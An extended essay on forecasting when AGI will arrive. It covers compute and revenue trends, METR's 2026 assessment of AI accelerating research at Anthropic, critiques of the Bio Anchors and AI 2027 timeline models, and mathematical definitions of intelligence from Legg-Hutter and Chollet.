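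Epoch AI estimated in August 2024 that the largest training runs could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030, when they would use about 10,000 times as much computing power as GPT-4's training did. Electricity would probably be the first limit, followed by the supply of chips. The estimate is more than two years old, and it concerns what is physically feasible if someone pays hundreds of billions of dollars. After studying Anthropic's internal data until late October 2026, METR saw no sign that a shortage of computing power, data or algorithmic ideas would block further progress there within 12 months. METR isn't confident of this, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

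Money could run out before electricity does. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in the part of 2026 covered by the data. At eightfold growth, the $100 billion in annualized revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic had reached by July 2026 would become about $51 trillion by July 2029, over 40% of current world output. Even at the 2024 rate, it would pass $10 trillion in 2030. So revenue growth has to slow within a few years, and spending on chips can't exceed revenue for long unless investors keep covering the difference.

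The economist Robin Hanson thinks the slowdown has already begun. He writes in *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, on Overcoming Bias, that AI companies' revenue has leveled off far below what would justify their current spending, and that people fear a market crash followed by deep cuts in AI development. Expectations matter here, much as they did for Lucas, because investors pay for data centers expecting AI to keep improving. A disappointing year could therefore reduce the spending that later improvements depend on.

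The effect of data is harder to judge. Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) compares language models to students, who learn mostly from textbooks until they enter a profession where they have to discover things themselves. If models eventually need to run experiments in the real world to improve, the time those experiments take will limit progress, though there was no sign of this by late 2025.

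### One training method replaces another

A new training method can speed up progress for a while because it starts with a small share of compute. Suppose reinforcement learning uses 1% of a company's training compute, and the total grows fourfold a year. The company can increase reinforcement learning compute 40-fold in each of the next two years, which raises its share to 10% and then to 100%. Extending the earlier trend would underestimate progress during those two years. After that, reinforcement learning compute can grow only as fast as the total, so extending the trend from those two years would overestimate later progress. *METR Time Horizons* uses this reasoning to forecast a slowdown.

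A larger change would be needed if LeCun is right that language models can't become AGI. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander disputes the common inference that AGI must then be far away. A paradigm here is a family of AI methods that share a basic design and way of training. Alexander lists the discoveries that led to current systems and asks how far back AGI would have to branch off from them. LeCun expects the first AGI to use deep learning but not language models. On that view, the missing discovery is about as large as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models.

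Researchers introduced the transformer nine years ago, so Lindy's law gives a 50% chance of a comparable discovery within nine years and a 25% chance within three. If AGI needs a discovery as large as deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the same law gives a 25% chance of one within about five years. Alexander thinks these waits are, if anything, too long, because the number of AI researchers has grown enormously and AI can now help them.

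#### Counting paradigms

The same calculation gives very different results for the other discoveries on Alexander's list.

| Last discovery of the required size | Year | 25% chance of another within | 50% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models | 2024 | 8 months | 2 years |
| Chatbots trained on human ratings | 2022 | 16 months | 4 years |
| Transformer | 2017 | 3 years | 9 years |
| Modern deep learning | 2010 | 5 years | 16 years |
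| Multi-layer perceptron, an early neural network | 1967 | 20 years | 59 years |

To choose a row, a forecaster has to know how large the missing discovery is, which people usually learn only after it has been made. "Attention Is All You Need" presented the transformer as a better way to translate between languages. The discoveries also overlap, since reasoning models are transformers and transformers are a form of deep learning, so where one discovery ends and the next begins is partly a choice about naming.

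The forecast also counts any discovery of the right size, although AGI might need a particular one. If only one in three such discoveries supplied what language models lack, the 25% chance within three years would fall to about 8%. Still, Alexander only needs to show that the wait could be short, and an 8% chance within three years is too high to ignore.

#### Where progress resumes

Alexander also argues that a new paradigm might cause hardly any delay. Companies have little reason to try unproven methods while language models keep improving. If the improvement stopped, he expects a few months of confusion while companies tried the ideas already in circulation, after which scaling would continue "from wherever it left off." Getting from the transformer to ChatGPT took five years, but Alexander says developers spent most of that time scaling up, and the data centers now exist.

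Reasoning models fit this account. They appeared as the gains from larger models were getting more expensive, and progress then sped up. But developers made them by training existing language models further, so they kept what those models had learned. A system that replaced language models might not be able to reuse that learning.

Commenters on Astral Codex Ten disagreed about whether present models could be made to learn continually. Several cited the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, who thinks that a system trained to imitate people can't be turned into one that keeps learning from its own experience. One reader concluded that developers must train a system to learn continually from the start. Another replied that companies could probably add continual learning to present models but have little commercial reason to, since they release a new model every few months. If the first reader is right,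 developers would still have their chips and engineers, but the new system would have to learn its skills again. It might learn much faster than language models did, but it wouldn't necessarily start at their level.

Alexander's own list also contains a 43-year gap between the multi-layer perceptron and modern deep learning. Researchers had the idea of a neural network with several layers throughout that period, but lacked the computing power and data to make it work well. Although that obstacle is much smaller today, the gap shows that a field can have the right idea for decades without knowing it. If language models stalled, investors might also cut spending just when companies needed money to search for an alternative.

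### AI speeds up AI research

The most detailed evidence that AI is accelerating its own development comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, conducted from August 12 to October 29, 2026. METR examined internal test scores, staffing, surveys and records of computing power, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to extracts quoted by Zvi, Anthropic's scores on its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Using all its evidence, METR estimates that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks has doubled, but it would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

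METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It tentatively estimates that AI's help accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, so without that help Anthropic would be improving at about 1.2 times the old rate. Other causes probably played a larger part in late 2025. The causes therefore seem to have changed during the year, even though a single growth rate describes the whole year.

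The published evidence for AI's role is mostly indirect. According to 80,000 Hours, the speed-up began around the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. Early in 2026, Claude did almost none of Anthropic's research work from start to finish, but by August it did about a quarter, with people supervising. Tom's Hardware describes a recurring test in which each new model tries to make training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

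According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the company's redactions by saying that revealing what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and might help others go faster. METR takes no payment for such work, but it depends on the companies for access. Mother Jones reports that one of the assessment's authors received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project. Outsiders have to rely on METR's judgment to an unusual degree.

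#### How large the speed-up is

The public data allow several estimates.

| Comparison | Speed relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index scores since October 2025 | 1.9 |
| The same scores, allowing for a one-time jump | 1.4 |
| Anthropic's models, with other companies' models included | 1.4 |
| Range across ways of analyzing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| OpenAI's models since August 2025, against Epoch AI's trend | 1.2 |

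The philosopher Toby Ord proposed the second estimate. Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier Claude models, and such runs tend to produce a one-time increase in ability. This is compatible with METR's finding about training compute, because computing power can grow steadily on average but arrive in steps. A trend measured from just before a step will look steeper than the long-run trend.

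If the jump had happened only once, however, later models should have brought the estimated rate back down. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Zvi reports that recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. This counts against Ord's reading, though three models are not many. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris responded differently, saying that the test scores were never METR's main evidence, only the part that Anthropic did not redact. He may be right, but outsiders cannot check the redacted evidence.

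*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives the third and fourth estimates. METR accepts that Anthropic's growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. If so, some of the later speed-up was Anthropic catching up with rivals.

The figure for OpenAI comes from its own version of the index, which rose by 16.4 points a year, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Epoch AI's trend is 14 points a year since late 2024. Comparing the two probably understates the change at OpenAI, because reasoning models had already sped up progress before Epoch's trend begins. Even so, the comparison is hard to reconcile with the idea that every leading company is now moving twice as fast.

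#### How much of it is due to AI

The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano replied to METR that growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. The economist Karthik Tadepalli develops one version of this argument in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026). He had earlier checked the acceleration against public data, expecting to find fault with METR's result, but the data convinced him it was real. In the paper, he asks what else increased along with AI's help.

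Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and this is separate from the computing power that goes into training the final model. Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher:

software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

If AI makes researchers twice as productive, they have twice as many ideas to test, so the company has good reason to double its research compute too. Progress then becomes twice as fast, whereas the extra labor alone would make it about 1.5 times as fast (2^0.55). On a logarithmic scale, labor therefore contributes 55% of the doubling and compute 45%. If a fifth of Anthropic's speed-up had other causes, as METR estimates, AI's direct share would be 55% of the remaining 80%, or 44%. Tadepalli also puts AI's direct share below half.

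The speed-up depends on both AI's help and extra computing power. AI's contribution will continue as long as the models exist, but growth in research compute depends on money. If spending stopped growing, part of the speed-up would be lost. This is true even if AI's help was the reason to buy the extra computing power and could arguably be credited with the whole speed-up.

The formula can also be used to check the productivity gains that Anthropic's employees report. In informal polls, users of the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. If that were true of all research labor, software progress would be nearly four times as fast (12^0.55), even with no extra computing power. METR's estimate of a doubling suggests that employees overestimate how much AI helps them, or that AI helps least with the work that limits progress.

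#### If the speed-up compounds

Better AI could speed up research further, which would produce better AI sooner. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

Anthropic has just made about two years of progress in 12 months. Suppose the next two years' worth takes six months, the next three months, the next six weeks, and so on. These steps would take 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 12 months in total, so progress would become infinite by October 2027. That can't happen, so the halving must stop at some point, but the arithmetic doesn't show whether it stops after one step or six. One step would bring two years of progress at the old rate by spring 2027, and six would bring 12 years of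 it by autumn.

The first halving has not happened yet. Anthropic writes in *When AI builds itself* that AI able to design and build its own successor is "not inevitable," although it could come sooner than most institutions are ready for. METR was told that the gains so far come mainly from AI assisting people, with some signs that AI will soon contribute more on its own.

### Companies or governments slow development

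On September 12, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang and President Donald Trump opposed it. Anthropic has said it would slow or pause only if rivals near the frontier verifiably did the same, because otherwise a pause would only change who leads.

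This limits how much a single company's decision can change a forecast. A trend in the best available AI continues as long as one leading developer keeps going, so only an agreement among all of them, or a law that binds them, would change it.

The effect would depend on what the rules restricted. Under Greenblatt's formula, halving research compute would cut software progress by only 27% if labor stayed the same. Stopping large training runs would slow AI sooner, but part of the slowdown might be temporary. If chipmakers kept delivering during a one-year pause and computing power quadrupled, the first training run afterward could use all of it, and AI might return close to its old trend within months. A rule that also limited chips or research would cause a more lasting delay.

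Deliberate slowdowns are the closest parallel to Lucas's argument, because people choose to slow down partly in response to forecasts and to charts such as METR's. If a forecast of AGI in 2028 persuaded governments to slow AI development, AGI might not arrive that year, but the forecast could still have been right about what would have happened without the slowdown.

### Errors in both directions

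These changes can also happen one after another. Suppose AGI was eight years away in October 2025 at the pace of progress at that time, and the pace then doubled. The table shows when AGI would arrive in five hypothetical cases.

| What happens after October 2025 | AGI |
|---|---|
| The old pace continues after all | October 2033 |
| The pace stays doubled | October 2029 |
| The pace stays doubled until the end of 2028, then falls to half the old pace as spending stops growing | End of 2031 |
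| The pace stays doubled for one year, then falls to half the old pace after a market crash | October 2038 |
| The pace stays doubled for two years, current methods stall, and the search for a new one takes three years. The new method starts two years' progress behind and then improves at the doubled pace | October 2033 |

Someone who extended the old trend would predict AGI four years too late in the second case and five years too early in the fourth. In the third case, AGI still arrives earlier than on the old trend, although an input has stopped growing. In the last case, AGI arrives in the same month as on the old trend, but only because the time lost in the search happens to equal the time gained from the speed-up.

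## Forecasts built on models of what drives progress

Unlike a trend line, a causal model can represent changes like these. If we expect spending on chips to stop growing in 2029, for instance, we can put that into the model and see how much later it predicts AGI will arrive. We don't need a theory of intelligence to do this. But we also have to know how much progress would be enough for AGI, and forecasters without such a theory have had to estimate that some other way.

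### Biological anchors

In 2020 Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, took the required level from biology. Her report, known as "Bio Anchors," forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The method has three steps:

1. Estimate how much computation it would take to train such an AI.
2. Project how much computation developers will have. Spending rises, chips get cheaper, and better algorithms achieve more with each operation. The combined quantity is called effective compute.
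3. Find the year in which effective compute reaches the required level.

GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train. For the first step, Cotra made several estimates, or anchors, and combined them in a weighted average. The central ones assume a neural network that does about as much computation per second as a human brain. The computation needed to train it depends on how long it must run before it gets feedback on its performance. If that takes an hour instead of a second, each training example needs 3,600 times as much computation. Cotra considered periods from seconds to years. A much higher anchor was the computation in the brains of all animals throughout evolution, since that process produced the human brain. For this estimate she counted only nematode worms and treated the contribution of all other animals as negligible.

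Cotra's model gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. In 2022 she moved her own median earlier, to 2040.

### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's reply

Yudkowsky criticized the method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). The essay opens with an imaginary 1988 conversation with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who had projected that AI would match people in about 2010. Yudkowsky argues that the amount of computation in a brain is a poor guide to how much an AI needs, because engineers will not build AI the way evolution built brains. In his view, whatever method first produces AGI will use computation differently, and Cotra's quantities might not describe it. He also pointed out that her median was 30 years away, which is how far off forecasters are said to place AGI no matter when they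 make the forecast.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, replied that Cotra had not assumed developers would use the methods of 2020. He read the report as giving a rough upper limit on the date, because by the time someone can afford to train a brain-sized network by brute force, someone will probably have done so or found a cheaper method.

Yudkowsky answered that an expensive method sets an upper limit only if it works. He suspected that a much larger version of GPT-3 would stop improving at about the level he expected of GPT-4. Karnofsky thought that a design fairly close to GPT-3's would probably work, given decades of improvement. He also thought Moravec's forecast compared well with the usual view in 1988 that AI was a long way off.

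Karnofsky was closer to the truth about the method, since AI has gone far beyond GPT-4 and the leading models are still large neural networks. But developers have added reinforcement learning, so nobody has tested the original design by itself. Yudkowsky was closer about the date. He had argued that AGI should come earlier than Cotra's median whether or not researchers kept using current methods, because if those methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would find something better first.

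If the 2052 figure is an upper limit, as Karnofsky's reading implies, the right conclusion in 2020 was that transformative AI would probably come before 2052, perhaps long before. Cotra treated 2052 as a central estimate because she thought the reasons it might be too late roughly balanced the reasons it might be too early.

### The parameter that was wrong

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026), Alexander revisited the forecast, drawing on a 2025 assessment by John Crox, who had compared a later version of the model with data from Epoch AI. Cotra's projections of spending and chip prices were fairly accurate. Her largest error was in algorithmic progress, where she assumed that efficiency would improve by about 30% a year, but it improved by about 200%, or tripled. Together with some smaller errors in the same direction, this put expected growth in effective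 compute at 3.6-fold a year, while actual growth was 10.7-fold.

Cotra's estimate of 30% a year came mainly from a single study of image recognition. Hernandez and Brown retrained six models dating from 2012 to 2019 and found that the computation needed to match the 2012 model halved every 16 months. Cotra thought this was probably too fast for transformative AI, because researchers can work directly on a narrow test with a clear score but not on a goal that nobody has reached. She therefore slowed the rate to a halving every 32 months, which is equivalent to 30% a year. The actual rate was a tripling every year, or a halving every seven and a half months. Her adjustment moved the estimate further from the actual rate, but the study's figure was already less than half of it.

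Later research explained part of the error. Estimates of algorithmic progress differ about tenfold between easy and hard tasks, and researchers had already made most of the easy gains on the 2012 task. In Norton's terms, Cotra generalized from one kind of task to another without a fact to license the step. Cotra had written that she spent less time on this parameter than on any other major part of the model.

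The later version that Crox assessed, Davidson's from 2023, added AI's help with AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. With Epoch AI's figures, the same model gives 2030. Alexander notes that this matches current opinion and finds it encouraging for forecasting. The result shows that the growth rates caused most of the disagreement between the model and today's forecasters, but not that the brain was the right comparison, because nobody will know the level AGI requires until it exists.

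#### One required level, two rates

A simplified version of the model shows how much the date depends on algorithmic progress. Suppose AGI requires 12 orders of magnitude more effective compute than GPT-3 used in 2020, which is about the distance Alexander gives. If computing power grows by a factor of c each year and algorithmic efficiency by a factor of a, then

years until AGI = 12 ÷ log₁₀(c × a).

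Epoch AI's figure for c is 3.6. With that figure, AGI takes 18 years if algorithms improve 1.3-fold a year and 12 years if they improve threefold. The second column of results below uses the same numbers until 2030, then assumes that companies stop increasing their spending and that cheaper chips alone increase computing power 1.4-fold a year.

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Computing power keeps growing 3.6-fold | Growth slows to 1.4-fold after 2030 |
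|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | 2038 | 2050 |
| 3-fold | 2032 | 2033 |

With steady growth, the error in algorithmic progress moves the date by six years. At the faster rate, the required level would have to be about three million times higher to delay the date by six years. This helps explain why Alexander found that the choice of anchor hardly mattered. Keeping only the most plausible one, a brain-sized network that needs to plan hours or days ahead, barely changes the model's estimates.

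With the slowdown, the same error moves the date by 17 years. Slow algorithmic progress leaves more than five orders of magnitude to cover after 2030, when growth is weak, compared with fewer than two if progress is fast. A forecaster with only a trend in effective compute could not have worked this out, because the trend doesn't separate chips from algorithms. The model is still too simple, because research needs computing power too. Algorithmic progress would therefore probably slow after 2030 as well, in which case 2033 is too early.

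### The AI 2027 timelines model

By 2025 forecasters could estimate the required level from AI's own record instead of from the brain. Daniel Kokotajlo had left OpenAI the year before and founded the AI Futures Project, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The project published a timelines model with its scenario *AI 2027*, which Alexander helped write. The model forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive, meaning an AI that could do an AI company's programming much faster and more cheaply than its best engineers.

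One version of the model starts from METR's 80% time horizon, which it sets at 15 minutes, and doubles it every four and a half months until it reaches a required level. The two main forecasters, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, put that level at ten years and a month and a half of human work, respectively. Each gave about a 40% probability to steady doubling and about 40% to an accelerating curve in which every doubling takes 10% less time than the last. The model then adds a few months for the AI to become cheap enough, and shortens the total to allow for AI speeding up AI research along the way.

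The forecasters preferred a second version, called "benchmarks and gaps." It first estimates when AI will reach a very high score on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks. It then adds the time needed to close each remaining gap between such tests and real work, for example the gap between short tasks and long projects. The forecasters relied largely on judgment to estimate the sizes of these gaps.

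#### The curve that reaches infinity

The physicist who writes as titotal examined the model's code in June 2025. In titotal's *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, the main target is the accelerating curve. The time it takes to complete n doublings is

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months.

However large n becomes, the total never exceeds 45 months, so the horizon reaches infinity within 45 months of the start. The table shows how this affects the forecast, with a working year taken as 2,000 hours and the model's later adjustments left out.

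| Starting horizon and required level | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes to a month and a half | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes to ten years | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds to ten years | 234 months | 45 months |

An AI whose starting horizon is 60 billion times shorter reaches the required level only eight months later. When a Reddit user ran the full simulation from this starting point, the most likely date was still in mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035. On the accelerating curve, the measured horizon and the required level therefore matter much less than the first doubling time and the 10% by which each doubling shortens. If each doubling were 5% shorter than the last, the limit on their total time would be 90 months instead of 45. Yet the original model used exactly 10% in every run.

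The forecasters expected acceleration partly because a person who can do month-long tasks needs few extra skills for two-month tasks, and they thought the same might hold for AI. titotal replied that year-long projects take years of experience, and that AI has far fewer examples of them to learn from. The forecasters also cited the faster doubling since 2024, but that could equally be a change to a new steady rate. Their most general argument is that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length, so the horizon must reach infinity at some point. Even if this is right, it doesn't establish when the acceleration begins or how strong it is, since the horizon could grow exponentially until 2040 and only then accelerate.

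titotal also objected that the forecasters had hardly tested the model against past data. Even the "exponential" version did not use the trend that METR had fitted to the historical record. It started from a present-day estimate of the doubling time, which could reflect a temporary burst of progress.

#### The forecasters' response

Lifland and Kokotajlo accepted several of the criticisms. They dropped one argument for acceleration, apologized for a widely shared graph that did not closely match the model's typical path, and paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. But they maintained that superhuman coders by the end of 2027 were a serious possibility. An updated version of the model had median dates of 2029 and 2030 for their arrival, with a 25–40% chance by the end of 2027. Lifland thought the chance would still be above 10% without any built-in acceleration. He and Kokotajlo also argued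 that forecasters have to estimate some important factors without data, and that their own model was the least bad available.

Zvi, in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, thought that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match to past data. By contrast, *The practical value of flawed models*, another response to the critique, calls it phenomenal. The response's author had already distrusted the accelerating curve enough to set its probability to almost zero when trying the simulation.

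Lifland and Kokotajlo suggest that leaving out a factor is also an assumption, since steady doubling amounts to setting the parameter to zero instead of 10%. But that is a reason to use a wide range of values, and the original model used only one. titotal's critique therefore shows that the accelerating runs don't justify their early dates, but it doesn't show that those dates are wrong.

By February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) had estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the speed in the AI 2027 scenario. They raised that estimate to about 75% in July.

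### The AI Futures Model

The project replaced the timelines model in December 2025. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the new model calculates effective compute from a company's chips, researchers and use of AI, and then divides the future into three stages:

- *Automating coding.* This stage ends with the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a company's entire programming staff. The model sets the effective compute this requires by extrapolating METR's time horizon to a level that the forecaster chooses.
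- *Automating research taste.* Research taste is skill at choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results. This stage ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher, which makes human AI researchers unnecessary.
- *The intelligence explosion.* Progress now speeds up or slows down depending on whether AI's research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find.

The model runs many simulations with different values for its parameters. Some values come from data, and the rest are intuitive guesses.

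With Lifland's median settings, the date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 in the old model to December 2031 in the new one. About two of the five years came from a smaller estimated speed-up from AI before it fully automates coding. The old model failed to account for research gains getting harder to find, and a bug exaggerated the help from early AI systems. Three other changes each added about a year: slower expected growth in computing power and staff, counting the computing power that researchers need for experiments, and new estimates for other parameters. The project says that these improvements to the model changed its forecasts more than new evidence about AI had.

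The shape of the curve still mattered as much as all these corrections together. Kokotajlo's version gave a median of 2029 for the Automated Coder if the horizon's growth accelerated, and 2034 if the horizon doubled at a steady rate. With steady doubling every four months, the rate since 2024, the median was 2030. He was also unsure whether a horizon of one month would be enough or whether one of 100 years would be needed.

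In August 2026 the forecasters added two other ways to set the level, coding uplift and AI revenue. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, concede that there may be no finite time horizon that corresponds to an Automated Coder. They prefer to use coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers at AI companies work with AI than without it. They estimate how quickly the extra speed doubles, so going from two to three times the speed without AI counts as one doubling, because the extra speed rises from one to two.

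Uplift is closer than a benchmark score to what forecasters want to predict. But they still have to decide how much uplift amounts to full automation and assume that the extra speed will keep doubling at the measured rate.

### The forecasts of November 2026

Three months later the project moved its dates much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless people deliberately slow development. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028, which would be close to AGI. In August Kokotajlo, the forecaster who expected the fastest progress, had put only a 50% chance on the Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. Zvi reports that Lifland's median for it had been about 2030.

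The main reason was METR's study of Anthropic, from which the forecasters calculate that AI's help now makes overall progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4%.

They then estimated the date in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, using only simulations with a speed-up of about 1.7 | February 2027 |
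| Extending recent growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in research speed-up per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending the productivity gains that employees report | Mid-2028 |

The methods give fairly similar dates, but they are not independent. Most of them rely on METR's study or on Anthropic's own figures, so if Anthropic's recent progress was unusually fast, most of the dates are too early for the same reason. On the other hand, most of the simpler methods leave out any further speed-up from automation, which would make their dates too late.

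The February date deserves the least confidence. The forecasters got it by keeping only the few simulations that matched the speed-up. This is sound if the model's equations are right and only the guesses for its parameters were off, but if the equations are wrong, the remaining simulations may match by accident. In the typical remaining simulation, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with the OpenAI researchers' complaints about their agents' taste and with METR's low opinion of AI-designed evaluations. Anthropic's unreleased models may be better, but this evidence suggests that the speed-up came more from coding and less from taste than the remaining simulations imply.

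When the forecasters also required the simulations to show a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the predicted dates became later, because simulations that met this requirement had slower growth than most. The forecasters investigated why the model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

### Where the models still extrapolate

Causal models are most useful when we expect an input to change. We can use Bio Anchors to calculate the effect of flat spending after 2030, and the AI Futures Model to calculate the effect of a shortage of chips for experiments. People who disagree about the date of AGI can also use these models to find which parameter they disagree about. The blogger Nostalgebraist noticed that Bio Anchors depended heavily on one or two parameters, and mentioned that the evidence for its estimate of algorithmic progress was thin, years before that estimate turned out to be wrong.

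But the inputs are often trend lines themselves, as Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress was. The required level is even harder to justify. Cotra inferred it from a resemblance between neural networks and brains, and the AI Futures Project infers it from the expectation that an AI with a long enough horizon or a large enough uplift can do the remaining work. Both are inductions from systems we have observed to one that nobody has built. Choosing the curve's shape requires a similar induction, because several curves can fit the horizons measured so far and still give dates years apart.

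The models have also been too confident. Bio Anchors gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecast of early 2026, and the AI Futures Model gave a less than 4% chance to a speed-up that METR reported within three months. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organization Apollo Research, had warned that Cotra's range was too narrow because the model used single values for rates that were uncertain and could change. The AI Futures Model varies many more of its parameters, but varying them cannot correct for a missing cause or a wrong equation.

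Forecasters can allow for such errors by adjusting the model's forecast, but they may adjust it in the wrong direction. In December 2025 Lifland moved his median for the Automated Coder from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly because of possible mistakes in the model and shortages of data. Evidence from 2026 pointed toward earlier dates. Kokotajlo kept the model's median but assigned more probability to both very early and very late dates, which is the better response when we don't know which way a model is wrong.

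## What a theory of intelligence would add

Causal models need a required level of AI, and forecasters have borrowed it from brains, benchmarks and productivity figures because they have no theory of intelligence to derive it from. A good theory would give them four things that they can't get from a trend:

- *A criterion for AGI.* In September Nvidia's Jensen Huang declared that AGI had arrived, and Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions," according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. With an accepted theory, they could have checked.
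- *A list of components.* If we knew which abilities general intelligence needs, we could see which ones AI still lacks.
- *The right measurements.* Some quantities may rise steadily without bringing AGI any closer. A theory would help us choose others, and work out what value they have to reach.
- *Predicted failures.* A theory should imply that current methods will fail at certain tasks, and researchers can then test whether they do.

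### Universal intelligence

The best-known mathematical definition comes from Shane Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. After surveying some 70 informal definitions, they concluded that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they turned this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, which can be any game, puzzle or job that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. V is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, where the total is never more than 1. The sum covers every such environment that a computer could simulate. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum.

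The weights favor agents that prefer simple explanations. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next, although 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers and gives 58 for the fifth. Legg and Hutter consider it intelligent to expect 10. Preferring simplicity is one possible answer to Goodman's puzzle about "grue," but *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to simplicity.

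The formula ranks simple agents sensibly. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it can only play chess. A basic program that records which actions earned rewards scores higher. AIXI, a theoretical agent, scores highest. It considers every computable environment consistent with its experience and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Nobody can build AIXI because no program can calculate K in general.

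The formula sets no score above which an agent counts as AGI. Legg and Hutter didn't know how people would score, and suggested they might not score much higher than some learning algorithms, since much of the brain specializes in processing the human senses. The weights also have little to do with what people want from AI. If the shortest description of chess takes 1,000 bits, chess adds at most 2^−1000, or about 10^−301, to an agent's score, and running a company would add far less.

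In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) made the definition usable by testing agents in randomly generated programs written in a language with eight basic commands. The choice of language affects the results, because a task with a short description in one language may need a long one in another. They note that a language resembling the real world would make the test more relevant, but someone would have to design that language and so decide which tasks matter.

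The formula can't predict when AGI will arrive, because it contains no term for computing power, data or research effort. Legg's own forecast of 2028 came from extrapolating the growth of computing power and data.

### Intelligence as efficient learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet rejects the idea of universal intelligence by comparing the mind to the body. A very fit person can run, swim and climb, but can't survive on Venus, because human bodies suit only a tiny share of possible environments. Minds are specialized too. People are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but they do worse than a very simple rule at finding the longest one.

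Chollet therefore measures intelligence relative to a chosen range of tasks, such as those people can learn. He defines it as the efficiency with which a system turns what it already knows and experiences into skill at new tasks. Leaving out some details, his formula is

intelligence = average of [skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)].

Generalization difficulty is the share of a task's solution that a system can't get from the simplest solution to the practice examples. If that simplest solution also works on the test, the difficulty is zero, and even a perfect score isn't a sign of intelligence. The measure divides by prior knowledge and experience so that developers can't get a high score by using unlimited training data.

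Chollet built a test on this definition, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows about three pairs of colored grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. The tasks assume only knowledge that people seem to be born with, such as a sense of objects, small numbers and basic geometry. Chollet wrote that no existing method, including deep learning, could make meaningful progress on the test. He suggested that a system that performed at human level on it could learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations, but he called this highly speculative.

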